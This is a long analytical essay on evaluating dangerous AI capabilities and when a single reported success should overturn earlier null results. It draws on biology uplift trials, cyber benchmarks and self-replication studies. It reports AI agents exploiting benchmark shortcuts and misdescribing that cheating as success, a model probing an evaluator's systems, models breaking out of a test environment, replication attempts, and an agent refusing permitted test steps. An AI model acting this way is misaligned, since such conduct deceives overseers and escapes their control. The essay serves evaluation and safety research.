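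A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so the lowest figure isn't necessarily the right one. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it discovered that a group of agents using the model had found unintended solutions to 11 problems in a web research test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, so marking them all as failures would have underestimated the agents.

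### The checks, fastest and cheapest first

The times below are rough estimates for a software task. They assume that the tester kept full records.

| Check | What it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the output and settings | Faulty grader, wrong model or setup | Minutes to hours |
| Read the transcript | Leaked answers, shortcuts, human help | Hours |
| Run it again | Luck, one success picked from many | Hours to a day |
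| Remove suspected shortcuts | Success that depended on them | A day to several days |
| Vary the task | Memorised answers, tricks that work only once | Days to weeks |
| Have another team reproduce it | Mistakes and assumptions of the first team | Weeks |

The first step is to test the output. Under the sample claim about industrial control products, an exploit works if it takes control of a fully updated copy three times in a row, which a tester can check in minutes. The tester should use a fresh copy, because the model may have weakened the one it was working on. The tester should also confirm the model's exact version, tools, budget and number of earlier attempts. In biology, testing the output may take weeks of laboratory work, so within a day experts can only look for errors in the plan.

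*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading the records of a test costs far less than running more tests. It recommends that the records include everything the model received, each step it took, and the grader's instructions and decision. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The second pattern exposed the CVE-Bench shortcut.

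A single run can take thousands of steps, so a person may need AI reviewers to find the relevant passages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving these reviewers the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too many cases, because people could discard false alarms but might never see a case the reviewers missed. People then confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

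A reviewer has to look at the commands the model ran and the files it opened, because asking the model is not enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited them. In 42.7% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning.

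Running the test again can show that a success was luck, but it won't expose a flaw in the test that is present every time. The GPT-4o agent could have repeated its CVE-Bench shortcut a hundred times without ever attacking the application. A failure to repeat is also weak evidence against the first success if real success is rare. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all of its next ten attempts about 90% of the time. If the original exploit still works on a fresh copy of the application, the model has produced a working exploit, whether or not it can produce another.

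If the transcript shows the model may have used a shortcut, the tester should close it and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with the web research problems. CAISI now runs programming tests offline and limits cyber tests to approved websites. But removing too much access can make a capable model fail. CAISI saw models use the internet legitimately to install software and read documentation, and a real attacker could do both.

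A shortcut can also itself show a dangerous ability. AISI once set a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but if it had broken in and found the answer, it would have shown that it could break into those systems, even though it hadn't done the task. The developer should record an incident like this as a separate report.

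The tester can vary the task by changing the product, the flaw or the details that a memorised answer would depend on. Flaws discovered after the model's training are especially useful. For one biology-related design task, Anthropic used unpublished genetic sequences, which the model can't have seen in training. If the model succeeds on the original task but fails on every close variant, it probably memorised the answer or used some feature peculiar to that test.

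An independent check by another team takes longest because that team needs access, has to build or inspect a test, and must agree on what it can publish. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, even though METR was mostly reviewing existing evidence.

A developer can usually inspect the output, read the transcript and run the test again within a day, and may also be able to close a simple shortcut. Suppose these checks catch three-quarters of the false reports in the running example. The false rate then falls from 2% to 0.5%, and a report that passes them raises the chance that the model has the capability to 88%. If the slower checks bring the false rate down to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 500 and the chance rises to 97%.

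If the checks show that the report is false, the second method has in effect produced a null result. A capable model would have had about an even chance of a real success, so the 7% falls to about 3.6%. This assumes that capable and incapable models are equally likely to produce false reports. All these figures also assume that the checks never reject a real success, and whether that is true depends on how the developer uses them.

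### Checking only the unwelcome results

A developer who keeps looking for a reason to dismiss a report will probably find one. If each check has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a real success, at least one of ten independent checks would reject it 65% of the time. In the running example, the chance that the model has the capability would still be above 50% after a report failed one of these checks, because most real successes would also fail at least one.

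Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 shows how selective checking can affect a safety argument. Opus 4.6 had reached the limits of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The survey asked whether it could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely and two said it was already possible.

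Anthropic contacted the last five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

The eleven who had answered "unlikely" could have misunderstood the question too, but Anthropic described no similar follow-up with them. If one in five of them had misunderstood it, about two answers might have changed in the other direction. The follow-up could correct only mistakes that made the model look too capable.

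METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It considered the answer scale a significant issue because the lowest option, "unlikely", was defined as less than a 50% chance. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so sixteen such answers can't show that the chance is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

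METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) listed this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence.

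In its next survey, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not follow up with respondents to clarify their answers. One of the 18 said the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that following up would lower these numbers, but published them unchanged.

Developers have good reason to examine a success more closely than any single failure, but failures can also be false. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable on one benchmark than it was. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench and found that the agent had sometimes refused to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous".

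A developer can guard against this by writing down its checks before seeing any results and applying them to every success and a random sample of failures. If it reads 100 randomly chosen failed runs and finds that a flaw in the test caused none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of all failures caused by such flaws.

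## How to decide which claim a confirmed success refutes

A report that passes the checks shows that the model did a particular thing under particular conditions. It refutes an inability claim only if the claim ruled that out. The developer therefore compares the success with the claim on five points: the task, the actor, the resources, the reliability, and how far along the harmful process the success got.

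The sample claim about industrial control products is that an amateur with $1,000, 500 attempts and only publicly available tools has less than a 10% chance of producing a working exploit. Suppose a data analyst with no security training produces one after spending $400 and making 350 attempts, using a private toolkit lent by a friend at a security firm. The task and the actor match the claim, and her spending and attempts are within its limits. But her success falls outside the claim because the toolkit was not publicly available.

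The success still refutes the claim that nobody could build such an exploit with this model. The developer has to keep to the narrower claim about people without the toolkit, and even that has less support than before, because the earlier failures may have come from poor tools. The developer can often settle the question by removing the mismatch, in this case by giving another analyst the best public tools and running the campaign again.

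The developer judges reliability by the rule it set in advance, which was to withdraw the claim after one confirmed success. The stage matters because an exploit that works on a test copy is still several steps from a blackout, so amateurs who can write the exploit may still be unable to cause a blackout.

### Writing a protocol and doing the laboratory work

Two studies of novices in biology seem to contradict each other. In one, described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten and treats those below five as infeasible because they lack an essential component. To check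 the scoring, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with the laboratory work itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

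The five successes without a model refute the claim that novices can't do these tasks. The four with a model do not refute the claim that models give novices no uplift, because that claim compares two groups and some people would have finished anyway. A single success can refute that claim only if people like the one who succeeded could not have done the task without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. This ratio is infinite when nobody can do the task unaided, and the paper recommends the closest scrutiny for such cases.

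A task can also be too easy to show uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for a model to help. The paper recommends choosing the task to fit an explicit risk model, then adding obstacles such as limited time or mislabelled samples.

Both main results can be true because they concern different stages. CSIS points out that the 4.7 figure measures the writing of protocols, not the production of a virus. The figure is also a ratio of odds, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If half of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times their odds would be a success rate of 82%, only about 1.65 times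 as high.

Suppose 12% of people with a feasible protocol then complete the laboratory work. About 6% of the internet group and 10% of the model group would finish, or roughly five and eight people in groups of 77. These figures are invented, but they show how a large improvement in planning could produce a difference in laboratory completion rates too small for this trial to detect.

The trial's small size doesn't explain everything, though. Its odds ratio is about 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which is evidence against a 4.7-fold effect on the laboratory work. A developer shouldn't apply an estimate from one stage to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

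Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that much of the novices' trouble in the trial came before the hands-on work. They reanalysed the DNA assembly task for the people with models. According to the original coding, 56 people had requested the right DNA fragments, but only 12 succeeded. That made a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, look like the main barrier. However, many of the 56 had requested several fragments, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, not 21%.

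The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore supports a claim about novices using mid-2025 models, but gives much less support to the same claim about a current model. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

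### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely when there is no effect. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result may mean only that the trial was too small.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Far fewer people did. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A non-significant result therefore had a 64% chance of occurring if the models doubled the odds, and at least a 95% chance if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so the non-significant result lowers the odds of a doubling relative to no effect by only about a third.

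The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Forecasters had predicted rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial is strong evidence that 27% was too high, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval.

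Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the model group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. In a statistical analysis combining all five of the trial's tasks, access to AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

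*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from much weaker evidence. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam, a new AI model, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges a small sample, a non-significant result and a large outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Participants relied solely on the model they received, so comparing the two groups can't show what either model adds to an internet search. The lack of a significant difference between the models is not evidence for the report's conclusion, though it would be some evidence if every plan was poor.

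Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for results like these. The developer first chooses the smallest effect that would matter for safety, $\Delta$. If $R$ is the true ratio of success with the model to success without it, the developer then tries to show that

$$\frac{1}{\Delta} < R < \Delta.$$

This takes two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out a ratio as high as $\Delta$ and one for whether they rule out a ratio as low as $1/\Delta$. If both do so at the 5% level, the developer can claim that any effect is smaller than the one it was worried about. Both tests pass when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $1/\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern.

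The usual test starts by assuming no effect, so a developer who runs a tiny trial is likely to get a reassuring result. With an equivalence test, which starts by assuming a dangerous effect, the developer has to rule that effect out, as in a safety case, and a tiny trial will almost always fail to do so.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of $\Delta$. The wet-lab trial passes at that level, because even its 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 lies between 0.2 and 5. It fails if the developer is worried about a twofold uplift, because 2.62 is above 2. The result therefore depends on $\Delta$, which the developer has to choose before seeing the data.

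A fivefold limit may be too lenient. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of this trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But a stricter limit needs a far larger trial. If models had no effect and 6.6% of each group finished, a trial would need about 640 people in each group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling, compared with about 120 for a fivefold effect.

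Even a trial that size would set a limit only for people like its participants, using the models they had. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that the trial covers a single threat model and may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped the models troubleshoot.

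### An expert success and a claim about novices

*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI-designed viruses that CSIS described earlier. The 16 viruses that worked refute the claim that AI can't design a complete working genome. They don't refute the claim that a novice with a chatbot can't make a dangerous virus, because that claim involves a different user, tool and kind of virus.

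Specialists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute did the work. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, and trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from one family of viruses. When six standard gene-finding programs failed to identify all 11 genes in their template virus, they wrote their own program. They then filtered thousands of designs by computer and screened the best in the laboratory. The template, a small virus that biologists have studied for decades, infects bacteria, not people.

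Even the claim about design needs careful wording. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the phage researcher Simon Jackson notes that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests natural evolution had improved on the AI's designs. Only the unmutated viruses would clearly refute a claim that AI can't design a working genome without later correction.

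The result is more relevant to claims about expert teams, since its actor and resources are much closer to the ones those claims describe. It weakens the claim that such teams can't use AI to design a novel pathogen, but doesn't refute it, because the outcome was different. The gap between experts and novices may also shrink. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI coding assistants are lowering the expertise people need to work with biological models. A developer who dismisses an expert success because novices couldn't repeat it should therefore recheck that assumption with each new generation of assistants.

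### What counts as self-replication

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that AI agents built on two downloadable models had replicated themselves, in 50% of trials with Meta's model and 90% with Alibaba's. OpenAI and Google had reported negative results for their own, more capable models, so the new paper looked like a refutation.

Pan and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent created a live, separate copy of itself. The agent already had access to the model's files and a computer that could run them. OpenAI's 2023 testing report on GPT-4 described a much harder task, in which a model would replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world.

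The successes refute the claim that no AI system of the time could start a working copy of itself. They don't refute the developers' claims, which were about other models and, in OpenAI's case, a broader task. But they cast doubt on any negative result that depended on the copying step. If a weaker model can do something and a stronger one apparently can't, the most likely explanation is that the stronger one was poorly tested.

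RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that AISI published in 2025, breaks the broader task into parts. A model has to get its own weights, get computing power, copy itself onto the new computers, and stay there. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI found that the best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them. This doesn't conflict with the Fudan result, because copying files on a computer the agent already controls is much easier than setting up on a new one.

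A score of 60% on these tests also doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of escaping. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to go undetected as well. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

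That judgment covers models released up to October 2025. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but CSIS's account describes them taking test solutions, not copying their own weights. In a safety case written in late 2026, the claim that models can't copy themselves locally is false. The claim that a current model can't replicate and survive on the open internet is unsupported until the developer tests that model, because the 2025 results are too old.

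### Changing the claim after the success

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and redefine the claim to avoid refutation. The developer in the earlier example said that its model could not carry out cyberattacks, then replied after the consultant's break-in that it had meant only attacks by amateurs with small budgets. The narrower claim may well be true, but the original claim had no such limits and is false. If the developer can add a new limit after every success, no success will refute the claim.

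Some late changes to a success threshold are legitimate. After the wet-lab trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because of limits in the materials they had provided to participants. They did not yet know which participants had used models, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one group.

A developer can apply the same standard to a safety case by asking whether someone who didn't know about the success would have set the same limits on the claim. Dated records often settle this. If the safety case named the actor and the budget before testing began, a success outside those limits doesn't require a change in the wording. If the wording was ambiguous, the developer can show it to reviewers who haven't heard about the success, along with descriptions of several possible cases, including the real one. If most of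 them say the claim covers the real case, the developer should treat the claim as refuted.

The new limit also has to describe something that real attackers lack. "Without the private toolkit" meets this requirement only while the toolkit stays private. "Excluding prompts that we have since blocked" doesn't meet it, because an inability claim has to hold even without safeguards.

If the change passes both tests, the developer should still record that the old claim was false and make a separate case for the new one. Popper accepted that scientists may change a definition, but he wanted them to re-examine the changed theory as if it were new. Earlier failed tests count in favour of the new claim only if they used the actors, tools and budgets that it covers.

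OpenAI was using the broader definition of self-replication more than a year before the Fudan paper, so the definition wasn't written to fit that paper's result. Anthropic's change to its novel-weapons threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 and concluded in June that Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether the people who changed the wording had already seen results from Mythos 5. Anthropic could have removed that doubt by publishing its judgment of the model under both the old and new wording.

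## How to decide whether one report outweighs earlier null results

A report of success can match an inability claim on every point and still leave the developer undecided, because a long record of failures points the other way. In the running example, the record is a hundred failed trials, and the report comes from a second method. The developer could follow any of three rules:

- Popper's rule: a single reproducible success refutes the claim, however many failures came before it. Until someone reproduces the success, the claim stands.
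- The odds rule: every success and failure counts according to its likelihood ratio, and the developer relies on the claim only while the odds of capability are low enough.
- The suspension rule: a credible report suspends the claim until the developer has explained the report.

### Popper's rule

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that scientists should treat a theory as false only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it and have stated that effect as a hypothesis others can test. He did not think one contrary observation was enough, writing that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science".

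This condition requires that the exploit's effect be reproducible, even if the model's success in writing it is not. A rumour that a model once hacked something does not meet the condition, but a file that takes control of an industrial control product does, if it comes with the record of how the model wrote it.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. When the prediction fails, logic alone can't determine which assumption was wrong. A developer who doesn't want to give up the claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore always attribute a reported success to something else, such as a faulty grader or an undisclosed human helper.

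Popper accepted such an excuse only if it could itself be tested. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They later blamed the odd motion of Mercury on another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and the error was in Newton's theory. "The model must have found the answer online" is an acceptable excuse because the developer can run the test again offline, but "Something must have gone wrong" is not, because no result would count against it.

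Popper also saw that his rule does not apply directly to claims about probability. The sample claim, that an amateur has less than a 10% chance of success, is compatible with one success or even several. Researchers need a convention for how unlikely a result must be before they treat it as a refutation. The developer's promise to withdraw the claim after one confirmed success is one such convention.

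The main weakness of Popper's rule is that it gives no guidance while the report is being checked. In the running example, the unchecked report raises the chance of capability from 7% to 65%, yet under this rule the claim that the capability is absent still stands. If wrongly accepting that claim does ten units of harm and wrongly rejecting it does one, relying on the claim at this point has an expected harm of 6.5 units, compared with 0.35 for giving it up.

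### The odds rule

The same two costs show when the developer can rely on the claim. Let $q$ be the chance that the model has the capability. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of $10q$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $1-q$. Accepting is at least as good when

$$10q \le 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{q}{1-q} \le 0.1.$$

The developer can therefore accept the claim only if the odds of capability are at most 0.1, a chance of about 9%. Kaur's general rule is that if wrongly accepting the claim is $L$ times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the odds must be at most $1/L$.

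The running example starts at odds of 0.25, a 20% chance, so the developer can't accept the claim before testing. The odds first fall below 0.1 at the 19th failure. After a hundred failures they are 0.075, and the likelihood ratio that would take them back to the limit is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.075} \approx 1.33.$$

A report is enough to overturn acceptance if it is more than 4/3 times as likely to come from a capable model as from an incapable one. The report in the example is 25 times as likely. Running the first method another 900 times would not have helped, because it had already lowered the odds as far as it could.

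The 1.33 is so low because the first method has a 30% chance of missing the capability altogether. The table shows the result after a hundred failures with a better method.

| Chance that the method misses a capable model | Odds of capability | Ratio needed to overturn acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.075 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.038 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 40 |
| 0% | 0.000007 | 15,000 |

An unchecked report with a ratio of 25 overturns acceptance in the first two rows but not in the last two. So a long record of failures can outweigh a report, provided the developer has good evidence that the method would have found the capability.

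The last row shows how the odds rule can go wrong. In the running example, a report that has passed even the slow checks has a ratio of 500. If the developer was certain that its method never misses a capable model, this leaves the odds at 0.003, and the developer would go on accepting the claim after another team had reproduced the success. But a reproduced success is a reason to think that the method misses some capable models. If the developer had allowed a 1% chance of that, the same report would have raised the odds to 1.25, more than 12 times the limit.

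With that allowance, the odds rule leads to the same conclusion as Popper's rule when the evidence is strong. Kaur gives a reproduced finding a likelihood ratio of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the procedure would produce a false finding. This assumes that the procedure always finds the capability when it is there. The second method in the running example finds it half the time, so its ratio is $0.5/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, both ratios grow without limit and outweigh any number of failures. Popper's rule is therefore the special case of the odds rule in which false successes are impossible.

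The result also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be odds of 1, and a report would need a ratio of more than 13 to overturn acceptance. If wrongly accepting the claim were 100 times as bad, the limit would be 0.01. The hundred failures would not have lowered the odds that far, so the claim would not have been accepted in the first place. A developer and a critic can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to rely on the claim.

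A developer could therefore respond to an unwelcome report by adjusting the starting odds, the chance that the method misses, the rate of false reports or the cost ratio. Changing the chance of a miss from 30% to 1% would be enough to let the developer keep its claim despite the unchecked report. Kaur's template for reporting null results calls for developers to publish the cost ratio, the starting odds, and how often the procedure succeeded against a positive control. This guards against such adjustments only if developers publish the figures before the report arrives.

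### The suspension rule

Under the suspension rule, the developer stops relying on the claim as soon as it receives a credible report, but doesn't yet treat the claim as false. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise treat a claim as unsupported when nobody has investigated a defeater. The burden falls on the developer because it has the model, usually has the best records, and is asking others to believe that the model is safe.

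The three rules lead to the following decisions in the running example.

| Stage | Chance of capability | Popper's rule | Odds rule | Suspension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 failures | 7% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| After an unchecked report | 65% | Accept | Reject | Suspend |
| If the report passes every check | 97% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| If the checks show an error | 3.6% | Accept | Accept | Accept |

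Suspending the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability differs from rejecting it only while the checks are under way. Suppose that rejecting the claim would delay the model's release by six months, and that there is a 35% chance that the model lacks the capability. Rejecting the claim at once would then waste 64 days on average, while suspending it for two weeks of checks would waste about five. Either choice avoids releasing a model that is more likely than not to be dangerous.

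The odds rule and the suspension rule can also conflict when the earlier tests were good. If the first method had only a 1% chance of missing the capability, the unchecked report would leave the odds at 0.063, and the developer could keep accepting the claim under the odds rule. If the checks take only days, suspension still seems better to me, because the 1% is an estimate and the report is a reason to question it.

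"Credible" needs a definition, or the developer can dismiss any report as not credible. A workable definition is that the report would refute the claim if true, and that it includes the model version, the output, and a record of the run so that others can check it. "Explained" also needs a definition, one that includes finding a shortcut, closing it and watching the model fail, but excludes failing to repeat a rare success in ten attempts.

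### Mistaken reports, false alarms and staged demonstrations

Many reports will be wrong, and some will come from people who benefit from them. If one report is enough to suspend a claim, all of these people have a reason to stage one. A rival may want to embarrass the developer, a campaigner may want a ban, and a security firm may want customers. The developer may even welcome a frightening demonstration because it advertises a powerful model.

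The odds rule can account for this. Suppose staging raises the chance of a false report from 2% to 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 25 to 2.5, but the odds still rise to 0.19, almost twice the limit. The chance of a false report would have to reach 37.5% before the developer could ignore the report, mainly because the hundred failures were weak evidence and had brought the odds only slightly below the limit.

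Checking the output also makes the reporter's motives matter less, since whether an exploit takes control of a fresh copy of the target software doesn't depend on who submits it. It is harder to verify that the model wrote the exploit without undisclosed help, so a neutral team should repeat the run from the stated starting point. Self-interest affects null results too, because a developer that wants to release a model benefits when tests find nothing.

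Several reports may also share one mistake. Two independent reports with likelihood ratios of 25 each would have a combined ratio of 625, but if both relied on the same faulty grader, the second would add almost no evidence.

False alarms are a more serious objection. If outside teams ran 50 independent campaigns a year against an incapable model, each with a 2% chance of a false success, they would produce one false report a year on average. The developer could manage that if each report took two weeks to check. With thousands of campaigns, the claim would be suspended most of the time. The developer can limit the damage by running the one-day checks first and by matching its response to the danger. For example, it might delay a release or add monitoring for a few days before withdrawing a model that people already use.

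A false alarm can reduce safety, because security teams use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model called Astra, acknowledges that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. That loss is one of the harms of wrongly rejecting a claim, and it makes the acceptable odds somewhat higher.

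The suspension rule may also discourage developers from testing thoroughly, since a company that does so is more likely to find a success and have to suspend its own claim than one that tests lightly. Giving weak tests little credit from the start addresses this problem. In the running example, if a developer stopped after ten failures, the odds would still be 0.136, which is too high to accept its claim.

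### Single cases in medicine and animal health

Doctors who report a suspected side effect face a similar problem. A patient takes a drug and develops a rash, but might have developed the rash anyway, so one case usually proves little. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben describe exceptions in which a single well-documented case can establish that a drug caused the harm. They give four kinds:

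- The drug or a product of it turns up in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone turns out to consist of the drug.
- The location or pattern of the injury is specific to the drug.
- Physical or chemical tests directly demonstrate the damage or malfunction.
- The treatment transmits an infection, for example through a contaminated product.

In these cases the harm itself is evidence of its cause, so the doctor doesn't need a comparison group. A working exploit with a complete record of the model writing it is similar. A novice who writes a good laboratory plan with a model's help is more like the patient with the rash, because some novices write good plans without a model. Even a definitive case doesn't show how often the harm occurs, so doctors still need larger studies to decide who should take the drug.

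A country that wants to export animals often has to show that it is free of a disease. This is a universal negative, like the claim that an AI model lacks a capability. Testing every animal is impractical, so vets choose a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals that the survey must be able to detect. With a design prevalence of 1% and a perfect test, 299 negative results from a large population give 95% confidence that the true share is below 1%. If the test detects only 90% of infected animals, vets need 332 negative results.

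*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) combines this kind of evidence into a probability that the country is free of the disease. The method assumes that vets find out whether every positive result is real before they calculate that probability. It also gives less weight to old surveys, because the disease could have arrived since. An AI developer has a similar reason to give less weight to old tests, because better tools and prompts keep appearing.

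A single confirmed case immediately ends a country's claim to be free of a disease. In January 2025, Germany lost its foot-and-mouth-free status after finding the disease in one herd of water buffalo near Berlin, even though it had not had an outbreak since 1988. It regained the status for most of its territory in March, after controls and further testing.

Vets can support a claim that a disease is absent better than AI developers can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. An infectious disease spreads, so if it has been present for some time, it will probably have infected enough animals for a survey to find it. A dangerous capability may never become that easy to find, because a model may keep succeeding on only one attempt in 100,000, or only with a prompt nobody has tried, however long the developer tests it.

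### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied something close to the suspension rule without a confirmed demonstration of a dangerous capability. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections if a model reached that threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

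The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was suggestive. Anthropic found that it did better than earlier models on tasks related to acquiring viruses and behaved more concerningly in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testers said that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model passed the threshold for ASL-3 protections, but it could not "clearly rule out" the risk, so it released Opus 4 with those protections as a provisional precaution.

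Anthropic still relied on findings that its models lacked dangerous capabilities for other decisions. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections on Opus 4, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. To reduce the chance of missing a dangerous capability, it tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training. The report to the decision-makers included every version's scores. A separate internal team criticised the findings before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided.

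The precaution was practical because Anthropic did not have to withhold the model. It added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. The filters sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and that acting early let it improve them before it was sure it needed them.

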